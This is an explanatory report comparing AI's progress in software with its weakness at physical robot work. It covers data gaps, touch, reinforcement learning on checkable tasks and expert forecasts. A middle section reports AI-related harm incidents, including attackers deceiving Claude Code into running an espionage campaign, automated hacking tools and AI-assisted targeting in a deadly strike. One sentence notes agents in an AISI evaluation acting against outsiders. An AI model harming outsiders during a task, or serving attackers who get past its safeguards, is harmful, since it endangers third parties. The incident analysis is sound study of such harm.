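At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The fastest robot the year before took more than 20 seconds. Locomotion is improving rapidly, but a running track is flat and predictable, and the robot does not have to pick anything up. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that laundry would be a more revealing test. When a robot lifts one corner of a T-shirt, the rest of the shirt changes shape, and a sleeve may be inside out or trapped under something else.

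Unitree's humanoids performed spins and backflips with human dancers on Chinese television in February 2026 without anyone steering them, but they only had to control their own bodies. As the robotics executive Brian Machado told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas a bag of crisps or a glass of water reacts to the way a robot grips it.

Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024. But people remotely controlled some of the robots' actions, so the event was mainly evidence of what the hardware could do.

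Even autonomous demonstrations of useful chores can mislead if the developer shows only successful attempts. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manipulation tasks, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months. But although the company had trained its robot on those specific tasks, the robot succeeded in only 52% of attempts and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, such as making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them.

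Fung suggests asking whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice and correct a mistake, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. A long, unedited recording can help answer the last two questions. Figure released an hour of uncut video in which its humanoid sorted packages with about 95% accuracy, recovering from occasional trouble but working about four times slower than an average worker. DYNA's robot folded napkins for 24 hours without help, which is useful evidence of endurance but doesn't show whether it could handle an unfamiliar item, such as a fitted sheet.

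## Reported incidents of AI-related harm

Incident reports are the best evidence that AI has already contributed to harm outside tests. Each report describes one event and often relies on the account of someone with a stake in it. The incidents range from break-ins carried out mostly by AI to cases where people only suspected that AI was involved.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity, which it traced to people using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded and that Anthropic banned the accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) presents the case as the first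 of its kind.

Anthropic blamed the cyberattack on a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* reports that, by Anthropic's account, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. Like Claude's share of Anthropic's code, this percentage doesn't show who made the important decisions or how hard the remaining work was, and outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's records. Anthropic had mixed interests in publishing the case, which revealed a failure of its safeguards but also advertised a capable model and a watchful security team.

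The models of 2025 were much weaker at hacking than today's, but spies who can try 30 targets need only a few successes.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC warned of a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Some attacks made services unavailable and others breached systems, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

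UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, citing TechCrunch, says the NCSC stressed that the attackers were finding old weaknesses much faster, not exploiting new flaws. They sometimes took only minutes to find weaknesses that nobody had noticed for years. These attacks therefore required much less skill than the best models showed on AISI's Zero Energy range. The harm came from speed and low cost, which matter most to organisations that have neglected basic security.

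According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also lead many of its customers to file reports.

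The FBI issued the first of two warnings on 13 November, about Artex, a free program that connects to outside AI models and automates attacks with little human involvement. Impacto Castex's *FBI alerta por ataques globales automatizados con inteligencia artificial* reports that attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, energy, health and other sectors. Attacks on South Korean financial firms compromised the personal data of about 67,000 people. Another breach, linked to a cloud backup service, led to attempts to enter more than 2,250 customers' systems. The number of successful attempts would be a better measure of the harm.

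The second warning, on 5 December, described AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. It followed break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used Artex to carry out the break-ins, according to a New York Times report summarised in Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. US agencies have not publicly confirmed this and China denies it, so the hackers' identity and their use of Artex are less certain than the break-ins themselves.

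### Damage to machinery and essential services

The published accounts of these warnings mention stolen data and disrupted operations but no broken machinery. Other cyberattacks in 2026 had physical effects. The table lists the main cases from Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*, and Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026).

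| Target | Physical effect | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | None; the attempt on its control systems failed | AI models did much of the technical work |
| Israeli food producer | Destroyed refrigeration compressors; most of a week to rebuild | None reported |
| More than 30 water systems in Minnesota | One plant stopped for about 90 minutes; no loss of water | Not established |
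| Water systems in other US towns | Changes in water pressure; precautionary advice to boil water | Not established |
| UK power plant | Four-day shutdown; no effect on the wider supply | Not established |

The 90-minute stoppage was in Braham, a small city whose water tower normally holds about two days' supply. Several other utilities switched to manual control. Nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks, but their operators kept the service safe, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*. These attacks did little harm because the utilities had spare capacity and staff who could run the equipment by hand.

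A link between AI and the water attacks is plausible but unproven. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written tools against Siemens industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and valves. Sabin writes that the same type of device has played a key role in the water attacks. But in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies name no attacker. They think the activity was probably reconnaissance for later disruption. They list injuries and equipment damage as possible consequences but report neither.

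The attackers may not have needed AI. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos said that recent attacks had hit small utilities whose controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. Straight Arrow News' *Officials suspect Iran is behind cyberattacks on Minnesota's water* reports that US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks, though President Trump has rejected this and blamed Minnesota.

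Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and GPT-4.1 while breaking into nine Mexican government bodies and stealing large amounts of data. At the water utility in Monterrey, Claude identified one system as important and as a possible route to the industrial controls. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that attempts to get into that system failed and that Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had compromised the controls.

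Help Net Security regards this as an early sign that AI can supply the engineering knowledge that most attackers lack. Dragos is more cautious, finding that the models sped up the use of publicly available methods but produced no new ways to attack industrial equipment. The case supports Dragos's reading better, because recognising an important system is much easier than knowing how to damage the plant behind it. The intruder at the Israeli food producer knew enough about refrigeration to destroy the compressors, and nobody has reported that AI provided that knowledge.

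On 3 November, the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said the UK would probably face AI cyberattacks on its critical infrastructure by 2028, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*. He was making a forecast, which suggests that the NCSC had not yet attributed a serious attack of this kind to AI.

### The PHP flaws, the Binance theft and the November outages

AI can also cause disruption when defenders use it well. In October 2026, security researchers who had audited PHP with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. In theory, the flaws could have let an outsider take over a web server without a password. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

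News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The best-documented harm therefore came from the precautions. Without the audits, the flaws would have remained for someone else to find, so counting this simply as harm caused by AI would be misleading.

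Rushing to fix flaws can also break things. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. People suspected AI, probably partly because the FBI published its Artex warning while airlines were cancelling more than 3,000 flights.

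The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. The only link to AI was indirect, in that the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent patching, which many organisations were doing because AI had found so many flaws. A list of AI incidents compiled soon after the outages might well have included all five.

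The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October was far more costly. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new thing about the theft was that the tool belonged to Binance.

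If Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI made the thieves better hackers. It shows that a company's own AI tool can give intruders another way to do damage. There is no sensible way to attribute a share of the $6.3 billion to AI, because the thieves might have found another route without the tool.

### The Minab school strike

The deadliest of these incidents was a military strike in which AI helped people choose targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Bloomberg puts the toll at 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A UN-backed mission reported 157 deaths in total, while Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives an earlier figure of at least 168.

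The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. A wall had separated it from the compound for about a decade, but the main US targeting database still listed the site as military. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the details come mostly from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

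AI entered the process through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and proposes and ranks targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude for the ranking. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven cut much of the preparation from hours of staff work to minutes.

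Officials told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams whose job is to reduce harm to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, but retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he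 did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

Most of these statements can be true at once. Someone may have approved a target that Maven proposed using a record that others had failed to update. Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, but this figure may have little to do with Minab, where the known error was in the database rather than in image recognition.

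It is much harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. The same record could have misled staff who worked more slowly, although they would have had more time to notice the playground in the satellite images. Palantir has since added features that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the features told Bloomberg that they have found some. This shows that software can help catch such errors, but it does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

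Maven's known role was to process information, while people ordered the attack and launched conventional missiles. The strike shows that AI can contribute to many deaths without controlling a machine, if people with weapons act on its output. It is not evidence that AI can act well in the physical world.

### Comparing digital and physical incidents

There are many more reports of digital incidents than of physical ones, but none of the available counts measures the rate of harm. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. This is not a count of attacks, because one attacker can have several accounts and a banned user may have done no damage. The number also depends on how hard Anthropic looked for violations, and it leaves out people who ran open-weight models on their own computers.

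The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to 31 August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These totals cover attacks of every kind, whether or not they used AI, and they end just before the autumn rise. To calculate how much AI adds to the danger, researchers would need to know which attacks used it, how many attempts failed and how many attacks would have happened without it.

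Reports can understate or overstate AI's involvement in an incident. A victim may see only that someone broke in, while the attacker or the company that runs the model has the best evidence of AI use. But security companies have products to sell, and a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame a powerful new technology than to admit to leaving a default password in place. Some incidents involve no attacker, as when the agents in AISI's own evaluation acted against outsiders.

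Crash counts for driverless cars can mislead unless they are compared with the distance driven. Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes may look like the longest list of injuries involving any AI system discussed here, but average human drivers would have had far more over the same distance. The figures for digital harm might also look different if anyone could count the attacks that AI prevented by finding security flaws before attackers did.

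The two kinds of incident also differ in severity. The digital cases caused large financial losses, data theft and short service interruptions, but the accounts of them include no deaths. The Minab strike alone killed more than 100 children. One event isn't enough to establish how often AI-assisted targeting leads to such errors, especially since the Pentagon has not released its findings or said how many of the 1,000 targets it later judged to be mistakes.

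Injury reports for robots other than cars would be hard to interpret even if they were complete. Few AI-controlled robots work close to people, partly because companies such as Amazon and BMW keep robots and people apart. A low number of injuries under those conditions would be weak evidence that the same robots would be safe in a kitchen with children.

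## Why software is easier than physical action, and when experts expect that to change

Researchers explain AI's weakness at physical work in several ways, and each implies a different remedy. If robots mainly lack data, companies can pay people to record more of it, but more recordings of the present kind will not be enough if robots need a sense of touch that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Moravec's paradox

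In 1988, Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that hundreds of millions of years of natural selection have refined the parts of the brain that animals use to see and move. People use these skills without effort, so they don't notice how much computation they require. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people find it hard even when it requires little computation.

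The paradox is a good explanation of why people misjudge robots. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that people, Hausman included, are bad at judging which robot feats are impressive. Robots can do acrobatics that few humans could manage, but picking up a can of Coke is very hard for them.

Evolutionary age is less useful for predicting which skills AI will acquire first. Running is an ancient skill, yet in April 2026 a humanoid robot finished a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, almost seven minutes faster than the human record (Physics World, 2026). Recognising objects by sight is ancient too, and neural networks became good at it in the 2010s, long before they could write useful programs.

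### Automatic checking and the training loop

Another explanation starts from how developers train models. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, which draws on interviews with experts, observes that AI already performs at expert level in some fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. An easy check gives developers a reliable signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A common version works like this:

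1. The developer gives the model a task with an automatic check, such as a bug to fix and the tests that the fix must pass.
2. The model makes several attempts, say 16. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
3. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward, r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The training software subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, from each attempt's reward. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
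5. The model moves on to another task, and the loop repeats.

The change in the parameters at step 4 is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log P(attempt i)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to an attempt, and ∇ log P is the direction of change that raises it fastest. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks the model can sometimes solve, but they don't have to provide example solutions.

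In *2025 in Review*, Breunig (2025) says that new training data for checkable tasks turned coding tools from better autocomplete into independent agents in less than a year. Breunig adds that programmers now experience AI very differently from people who use it for writing or design as a result. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable rewards may make a model's abilities more uneven, though they did not test this.

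The same loop works for a robot, but it is much slower. Suppose an attempt takes three minutes and putting the objects back takes another minute. A robot working around the clock would make 360 attempts a day and would take about 7.6 years to reach a million. A thousand copies of a coding agent, also at three minutes per attempt, would reach a million in about two days. A company could buy a thousand robots, but it would have to repair them, and a camera system or a person would have to judge whether each towel was properly folded.

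### The 100,000-year data gap

Models also learn from examples that people have produced, and far more examples exist for language than for robots. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) of the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a current vision-language model. Training robots requires recordings that combine video with motor commands, and the largest such collection reported by August 2025 held about one year's worth.

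A simple calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens, a plausible size for a training set, is about 11 trillion words. Reading them at 240 words a minute, day and night, would take about 90,000 years.

Teams had collected the year's worth of robot data in under a year, so Goldberg calculates that matching the language data at that rate would take 100,000 years. This figure illustrates the gap and is not a forecast, and it is very sensitive to the collection rate. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years, or in about six if it grew tenfold annually. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each recording 20 hours a day, would need 12 years.

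Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can fill the data gap soon. Simulators work well for robots that fly or walk, but they are unreliable for handling objects, which involves tiny deformations and changing friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but it is extremely difficult to recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from flat images.

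Goldberg proposes combining machine learning with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to do paid work and record data while doing it. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. This is far more data than the largest collection in Goldberg's comparison, but it covers a narrow range of work.

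Other roboticists disagree about how much data alone can achieve. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a debate among six of them at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for the data-driven approach. Tedrake's team had trained a two-armed robot to core and slice apples, and as the demonstrations covered more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program. Aude Billard replied that real-world robot data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly. Leslie Kaelbling warned that systems built without an understanding of the underlying mechanics may work for a while and then suddenly fail.

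Collecting data has also become much cheaper. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* gives the example of Mobile ALOHA, a four-armed kit for recording demonstrations, which costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. Another system, UMI, lets people record demonstrations with a hand-held tool instead of a robot.

It is also unclear whether robots need as much data as language models do. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. LeCun is measuring the amount of information. Measured in time, as Goldberg does, the child has only four years of experience, yet can handle most household objects better than a robot can. Perhaps an hour of seeing and touching contains far more useful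 information than an hour of reading, or perhaps much of the skill comes from evolution, as Moravec thought. Either way, 100,000 years is a poor estimate of how much data a robot needs.

Recent company claims also suggest that robots can learn new jobs with little additional training. In August 2026, the robotics company Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration. Its competitor Skild AI soon said the same of its own model, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Galbot's warehouse robot needs retraining for every new product, but the company says this takes only five minutes. If these claims are also true for objects the companies did not choose, developers will still need a large initial collection of data but much less for each new job.

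### Touch and force

More data will help less if it leaves out something essential. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks it leaves out touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand.

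A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Brooks argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record and transmit them. No comparable technology exists for touch, so developers can't collect touch data on a large scale.

Most learned robot policies control where the hand goes, not how hard it pushes. The difference matters when the robot is slightly wrong about where an object is. Engineers often make an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target:

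F = k(x_target − x)

F is the force, k is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and the bracket is the distance between the target and the hand's actual position. Suppose a robot aims for a point five millimetres beyond the surface of a plate. With a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object, but with a stiffness of 200, it presses with a harmless one newton. A robot that only tries to reach exact positions behaves like the stiff spring.

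Roboticists have used adjustable stiffness for more than 40 years. A robot that writes on a whiteboard can be soft in the direction of the board, so it doesn't crush the pen, and stiff along the board's surface, so it draws clean lines. But someone must know the task well enough to choose these settings. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, who used to work at Boston Dynamics, says that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn these settings.

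A robot without good force control can partly compensate by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver goes slowly enough to control the car's position precisely. A faster computer would cut the minutes that language models take to run between movements, but a robot without good force control would still have to handle a wine glass slowly.

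Roboticists disagree about whether the hardware is also to blame. Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (2026) calls the design of dexterous hands the biggest technological challenge. Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that existing hardware is incredibly capable when a person steers it. There is some evidence for both views. People steering Butter-Bench's robot vacuum cleaner did more than twice as well as the best model, so the robot's software was the weak part. But 1X's NEO was slow even with a person steering it, so its body or controls probably limited it too.

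### Wear and the cost of mistakes

Robots wear out and overheat, and better AI may not fix this. The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes of rest, according to an analyst quoted by Understanding AI. At Agility Robotics, several robots began to collapse when they crouched. Engineers traced the fault to a circuit board that had gradually bent until crouching disconnected a cable. The problem appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it.

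Physical mistakes are also harder to undo and can be more dangerous. A robot can't undo breaking a plate the way a programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file. Most legged humanoids have to keep adjusting their balance, so they fall if their motors stop. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions has about eight times the mass and falls twice as far, so it lands with about 16 times the energy. Small humanoids that seem safe to stand beside are therefore poor evidence that full-sized ones are safe. 1X has made its home robot light and flexible to reduce the danger, but the company still excludes families with young children from its first home tests.

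### Cases that separate the explanations

Code is recent in evolutionary terms, easy to check, rich in data and free of physical contact, so its success fits every explanation. Other skills are more informative:

| Skill | Ancient? | Cheap automatic check? | Plentiful, realistic practice or data? | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to pass tests | No | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Designing tests and judging arguments | No | No | Plenty of text | Mostly below skilled people |
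| Running and dancing | Running is | Yes, in a simulator | Yes | Faster than people at running |
| City driving | No | Partly | Yes | Fewer injury crashes than average drivers |
| Handling varied household objects | Yes | Rarely | No | Unreliable |

Running shows that physical action is not always hard for AI. Developers train the controller through huge numbers of simulated attempts, and the simulator is accurate enough because the robot touches little except the floor. Newer motors also helped. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that they can absorb the impact when a learned movement goes wrong, whereas robots with conventional motors broke. Yet when the magazine asked whether two of the leading humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway, people who had worked on them said no. Robots' balance improved much faster than their ability to deal with varied objects.

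Driving supports the data explanation. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's 271 million driverless miles amount to about 1,500 years of experience. The cars collected much of this data after they worked well, so it is partly a result of their success as well as a cause. Driving also needs no sense of touch. The failures in construction zones suggest that even this much experience does not cover every unusual situation.

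The best evidence that automatic checking matters, apart from whether a task is physical, comes from the digital tasks in METR's collection that call for judgment. Models do worse on these than on tasks with an automatic check, even though the tasks need no robot and models have read plenty of relevant text. Simulated manipulation shows that an automatic check isn't enough by itself. A program can score millions of attempts to pick up a simulated glass, but a robot trained this way may drop a real one because the simulator gets the friction wrong.

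So AI seems to improve fastest when it can practise cheaply, in realistic settings, with a program to score the results. Programming meets all three conditions, while handling household objects with a robot meets almost none, partly because missing touch data and fragile hardware make practice less realistic and more expensive. This explains the record better than a skill's evolutionary age or its need for physical action does alone, though a few cases chosen with hindsight cannot show how much each factor contributes.

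### Language models that operate robots

One way to close the gap is to use progress in software to improve robots. For example, a language model can write a robot's control program, which turns robot control into a programming problem that the model can practise in a simulator.

*Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) argues that robot skills could spread much faster if language models operated robots. Developers now usually customise a model for each type of robot and run it on the robot itself. A language model runs in a data centre and could operate many kinds of robot through their existing software. An improved model would reach every connected robot at once, without new sensors or computers.

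Isola accepts that language models are still far worse at controlling robots than dedicated systems, and that delays and unreliability rule out some uses. But the models are improving quickly. OpenAI's Astra models went from 46 to 71 points on Artificial Analysis' simulated humanoid test within one version. However, a language model cannot respond to forces that the robot doesn't measure, so using one to control a robot looks most promising for jobs where the hard part is deciding what to do, such as finding the right package, rather than delicate contact.

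### Learning from human video

The other route is to train robot policies on recordings of people. A network first learns how hands and objects move during everyday activities from a very large collection of videos. Developers then train it on a smaller set of robot recordings that include motor commands, so that it learns to move the robot's joints usefully. People can make the videos while doing ordinary chores, without having or steering a robot. Tesla has equipped workers with helmets and backpacks that carry five cameras, according to a press report that Brooks cites.

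Brooks thinks it is a mistake to expect robots to learn dexterity from video, because a video of someone opening a jar does not show how hard they grip it. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, thinks that even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely leave more work to do. But in Figure's test of Helix 2.5, a year after Brooks's article, human video raised success in unfamiliar homes from 9% to 56%.

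The result does not refute Brooks, because Figure chose chores that need little dexterity. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, who explains that folding towels and T-shirts requires little force at the wrist, no sense of touch in the fingers and a precision of only one to three centimetres. A robot that learned from video to fasten shirt buttons or wash wine glasses in unfamiliar homes would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

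Some laboratories are trying to record what video leaves out. Rus's team at MIT has volunteers cook while wearing sensors that measure their fingertip pressure, muscle movement and gaze. Agrawal's group attaches a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer controls the robot's fingers and feels some of the forces at its joints. These recordings contain more useful information than video but are harder to collect in millions of homes.

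### AISI's interviews about remaining barriers

Forecasts for AI in general often leave out physical work. AISI's interview study, for example, concerns AI that could automate most cognitive labour. AISI mostly interviewed experts who think enlarging today's language models will be enough to produce such AI, so their answers do not represent the whole field. The study's summary does not give the number of interviews.

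The study identifies eight limitations, six of which the summary describes: weak performance on tasks that are hard to check, trouble with long tasks, trouble in messy environments, unreliability, difficulty learning on the job and a lack of original insight. As an example of trouble in messy environments, AISI cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit.

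AI progress has already outpaced part of the study. AISI used METR's older seven-month doubling time to predict that models would complete month-long software tasks half the time by 2030. If the length of tasks they can complete at that rate keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would grow from one working week to one working month in about seven months, or by mid-2027. Most interviewees also called the lack of original scientific insight a major shortcoming. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Mathematical results are unusually easy to check, so this is weaker evidence of progress on original scientific insight.

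Several of these limitations apply to robots too. Physical Intelligence's latest model remembers what it has done by compressing its observations into text, but only for up to 15 minutes. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, expects general-purpose AI companies to solve long-term planning while robotics companies supply skills that last five to ten minutes. Understanding AI questions whether planning and physical skills can be separated this way, because people often change their plans based on what they learn while working with their hands.

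### Forecasts for robots

Most roboticists who have given even a rough timescale expect general physical skill to take a long time. After interviewing many of them, Understanding AI concluded in 2026 that overcoming all the obstacles would take "many years — maybe even decades". Tedrake argues that data is the key, but he also says solving robotics may take decades. *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances, puts major breakthroughs in robot hardware about 15 years away.

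Brooks has made the most precise forecasts. In 2025, he wrote that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. His *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* predicts that deployed robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) keeps an older forecast that dexterous hands will be generally available no earlier than 2030, and he hopes they will be by 2040. He also expects no affordable robot that can find its way around almost any American home before 2035.

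Brooks's argument about dexterity is mainly that touch data is missing, but he also stresses how slowly new machines come into wide use. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Nearly 40 years later, driverless taxis are still a tiny share of American cars. Brooks has a commercial interest in the subject, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids. But he publishes his forecasts and reviews them every year, so readers can check his record.

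Others are more optimistic. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*). Elon Musk has said that Tesla could be making a million Optimus robots a year by then, according to TechSpot. Musk has a financial interest in the robots, and the same article quotes other robot builders who think household help is far beyond current abilities.

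These forecasts do not necessarily conflict, because they concern different achievements. A $19,000 robot that learns to fold towels from a video could be on sale in 2029 and still be very bad at handling buttons. In a survey published by the design firm StudioRed, 53.7% of over 200 robotics developers and industrial designers expected "high-level adaptive autonomy" within five years (Robotics and Automation News, 2025). The term referred to robots that adjust to new tasks and places without constant human control. This definition is also loose, because it would include robots that need quite frequent control.

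Experts disagree widely in surveys about specific tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes a 2019 survey in which 16 machine learning researchers estimated the chance that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years. The median estimate was 55%, but the answers ranged from 10% to 100%, with the middle half between 27% and 90%. The median estimate for within 20 years was 92%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, with around 250 estimates for each task. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of choosing to. The researchers surveyed expected installing the electrical wiring in a new home to become feasible in 17 years, proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 22 years, and solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize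 problem, in 27 years.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of those, and OpenAI's solution came less than three years after the survey's publication. Researchers had expected AI to wire a house a decade before it solved such a problem, but it solved the problem first. They may have judged each task by how hard people find it, a mistake Moravec warned about, and given too little weight to how easily a computer can check a proof.

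Forecasters still tend to underestimate progress on checkable work. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel predicted that the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview (Naam gives four hours), according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

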